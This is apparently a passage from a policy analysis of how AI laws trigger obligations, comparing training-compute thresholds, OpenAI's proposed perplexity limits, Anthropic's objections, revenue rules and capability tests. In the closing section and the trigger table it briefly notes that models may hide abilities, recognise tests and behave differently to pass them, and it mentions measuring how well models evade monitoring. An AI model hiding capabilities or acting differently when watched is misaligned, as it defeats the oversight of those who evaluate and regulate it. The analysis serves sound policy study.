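Two other papers from 2024 set out the main positions in the debate. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer attention, but not as the sole basis for deciding what their developers must do. Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. The two positions are partly compatible, because a filter can be useful even if it measures danger poorly. Its usefulness depends mainly on how many dangerous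 models fall below the threshold.

### Strong models below the thresholds

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. By late 2026, some of these models had advanced the frontier.

The disclosure covers most of the year's models, but not necessarily the most capable ones. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning and that many models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. But a commenter points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded that figure. California's threshold may therefore cover Anthropic's best models and miss others that are only slightly weaker.

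In 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute"), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

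David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He later said that this threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

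Sacks is right about the cost to small firms, but his comparison with leading models is doubtful. At 40% of rated speed, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, then many strong models used less than ten times as much compute as a 10²⁵ run, not 100 times as much.

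Even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss some important models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3's base model, matched GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index. Even if the outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 used about 100 times as much compute as V3. The example combines all the main objections to training thresholds, because DeepSeek had efficient methods, R1 does much of its reasoning at run time, and American officials accuse the company of distillation.

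As efficiency improves, any fixed threshold also corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach takes only 10²⁵ operations 15 months later. Anthropic's proposed tenfold reduction would therefore offset little more than a year of progress, or about two years if efficiency grows threefold a year.

Lawmakers must therefore choose whether a threshold should keep covering models of the same capability or only the few largest models, as Belfield expected it to. The first goal requires lowering the threshold as methods improve, while the second requires raising it as the leaders' training compute grows.

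Lower training requirements also make international monitoring harder. backslashN cites a proposal, Plan A, under which developers could publish their methods safely because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. But a cluster need not be very large to perform 10²⁶ operations. Alps could do it in about a year at the 30% of rated speed that the Swiss team achieved. Switzerland would still lack Anthropic's methods, which took far more compute to discover than one training run uses. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict compute for research as a whole. Such rules would be closer to limits on chips, and evidence about total holdings would be relevant to them.

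### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining. This would take better methods into account, because a more efficient method lowers the prediction loss even if training compute stays the same. A loss of 0.9 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 41%, and a loss of 0.7 means 50%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures contain the same information.

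Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measures. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

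Developers could move through Pachocki's window quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's published results for 13 models and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The models were tested on OpenAI's own computer code, so the trend may not hold for other text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison with older models.

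Companies' models are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, giving a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. The second model then appears to have passed Pachocki's window, although it predicts no better than the first. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so this problem would arise immediately. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem, provided both companies used the same text.

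Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he objected to using loss alone as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") summarises his three objections. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

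The first objection has the clearest evidence. Kaplan compared OpenAI models on a capability index where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, as it does on Epoch's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is about a year's progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A perplexity limit would have detected almost none of that progress.

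Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measures, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using it alone. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His list is more complete but harder to turn into a rule, because developers would have to agree on how to measure and weigh each item. Both companies would also be bound by any limit they agreed on, so each has a reason to prefer a measure that suits its own models.

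### What each trigger misses

Regulators can also base rules on a developer's size or on tests of what a model can do.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient and distilled models, and reasoning at run time |
| Developer's revenue | At any time | Strong models from new firms, universities and state laboratories |
| Capability tests | After at least some training | Abilities that testers do not look for or that a model hides |
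| Pretraining loss | During training | Gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning |
| National chip total | At any time, but with large errors | Who uses the chips and what they train |

Capability tests measure danger most directly, but they come late and may become less reliable. Pachocki expects future models to recognise more often when they are being tested, and a dangerous model that behaves differently during a test could pass it. Revenue is easy to verify and hard to disguise, but a rule based on it would miss a strong model from a laboratory like MBZUAI's, which has state backing instead of large sales.

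How a law combines these triggers matters as much as where it sets them. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both its compute and its revenue thresholds. This exempts small firms, but also any large company that trains efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶ operations. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover that large company, but also a supermarket chain that trains a small model to forecast sales.

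A better combination might use one very large training run to identify a frontier developer, and require tests of every strong model that developer releases. If Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10²⁶, the rule would also cover its smaller ones. It would still miss DeepSeek-R1 if DeepSeek had never trained anything above the threshold. Testing all prominent new models would catch a model like R1, but if the tests came after release, anyone could already have downloaded it.
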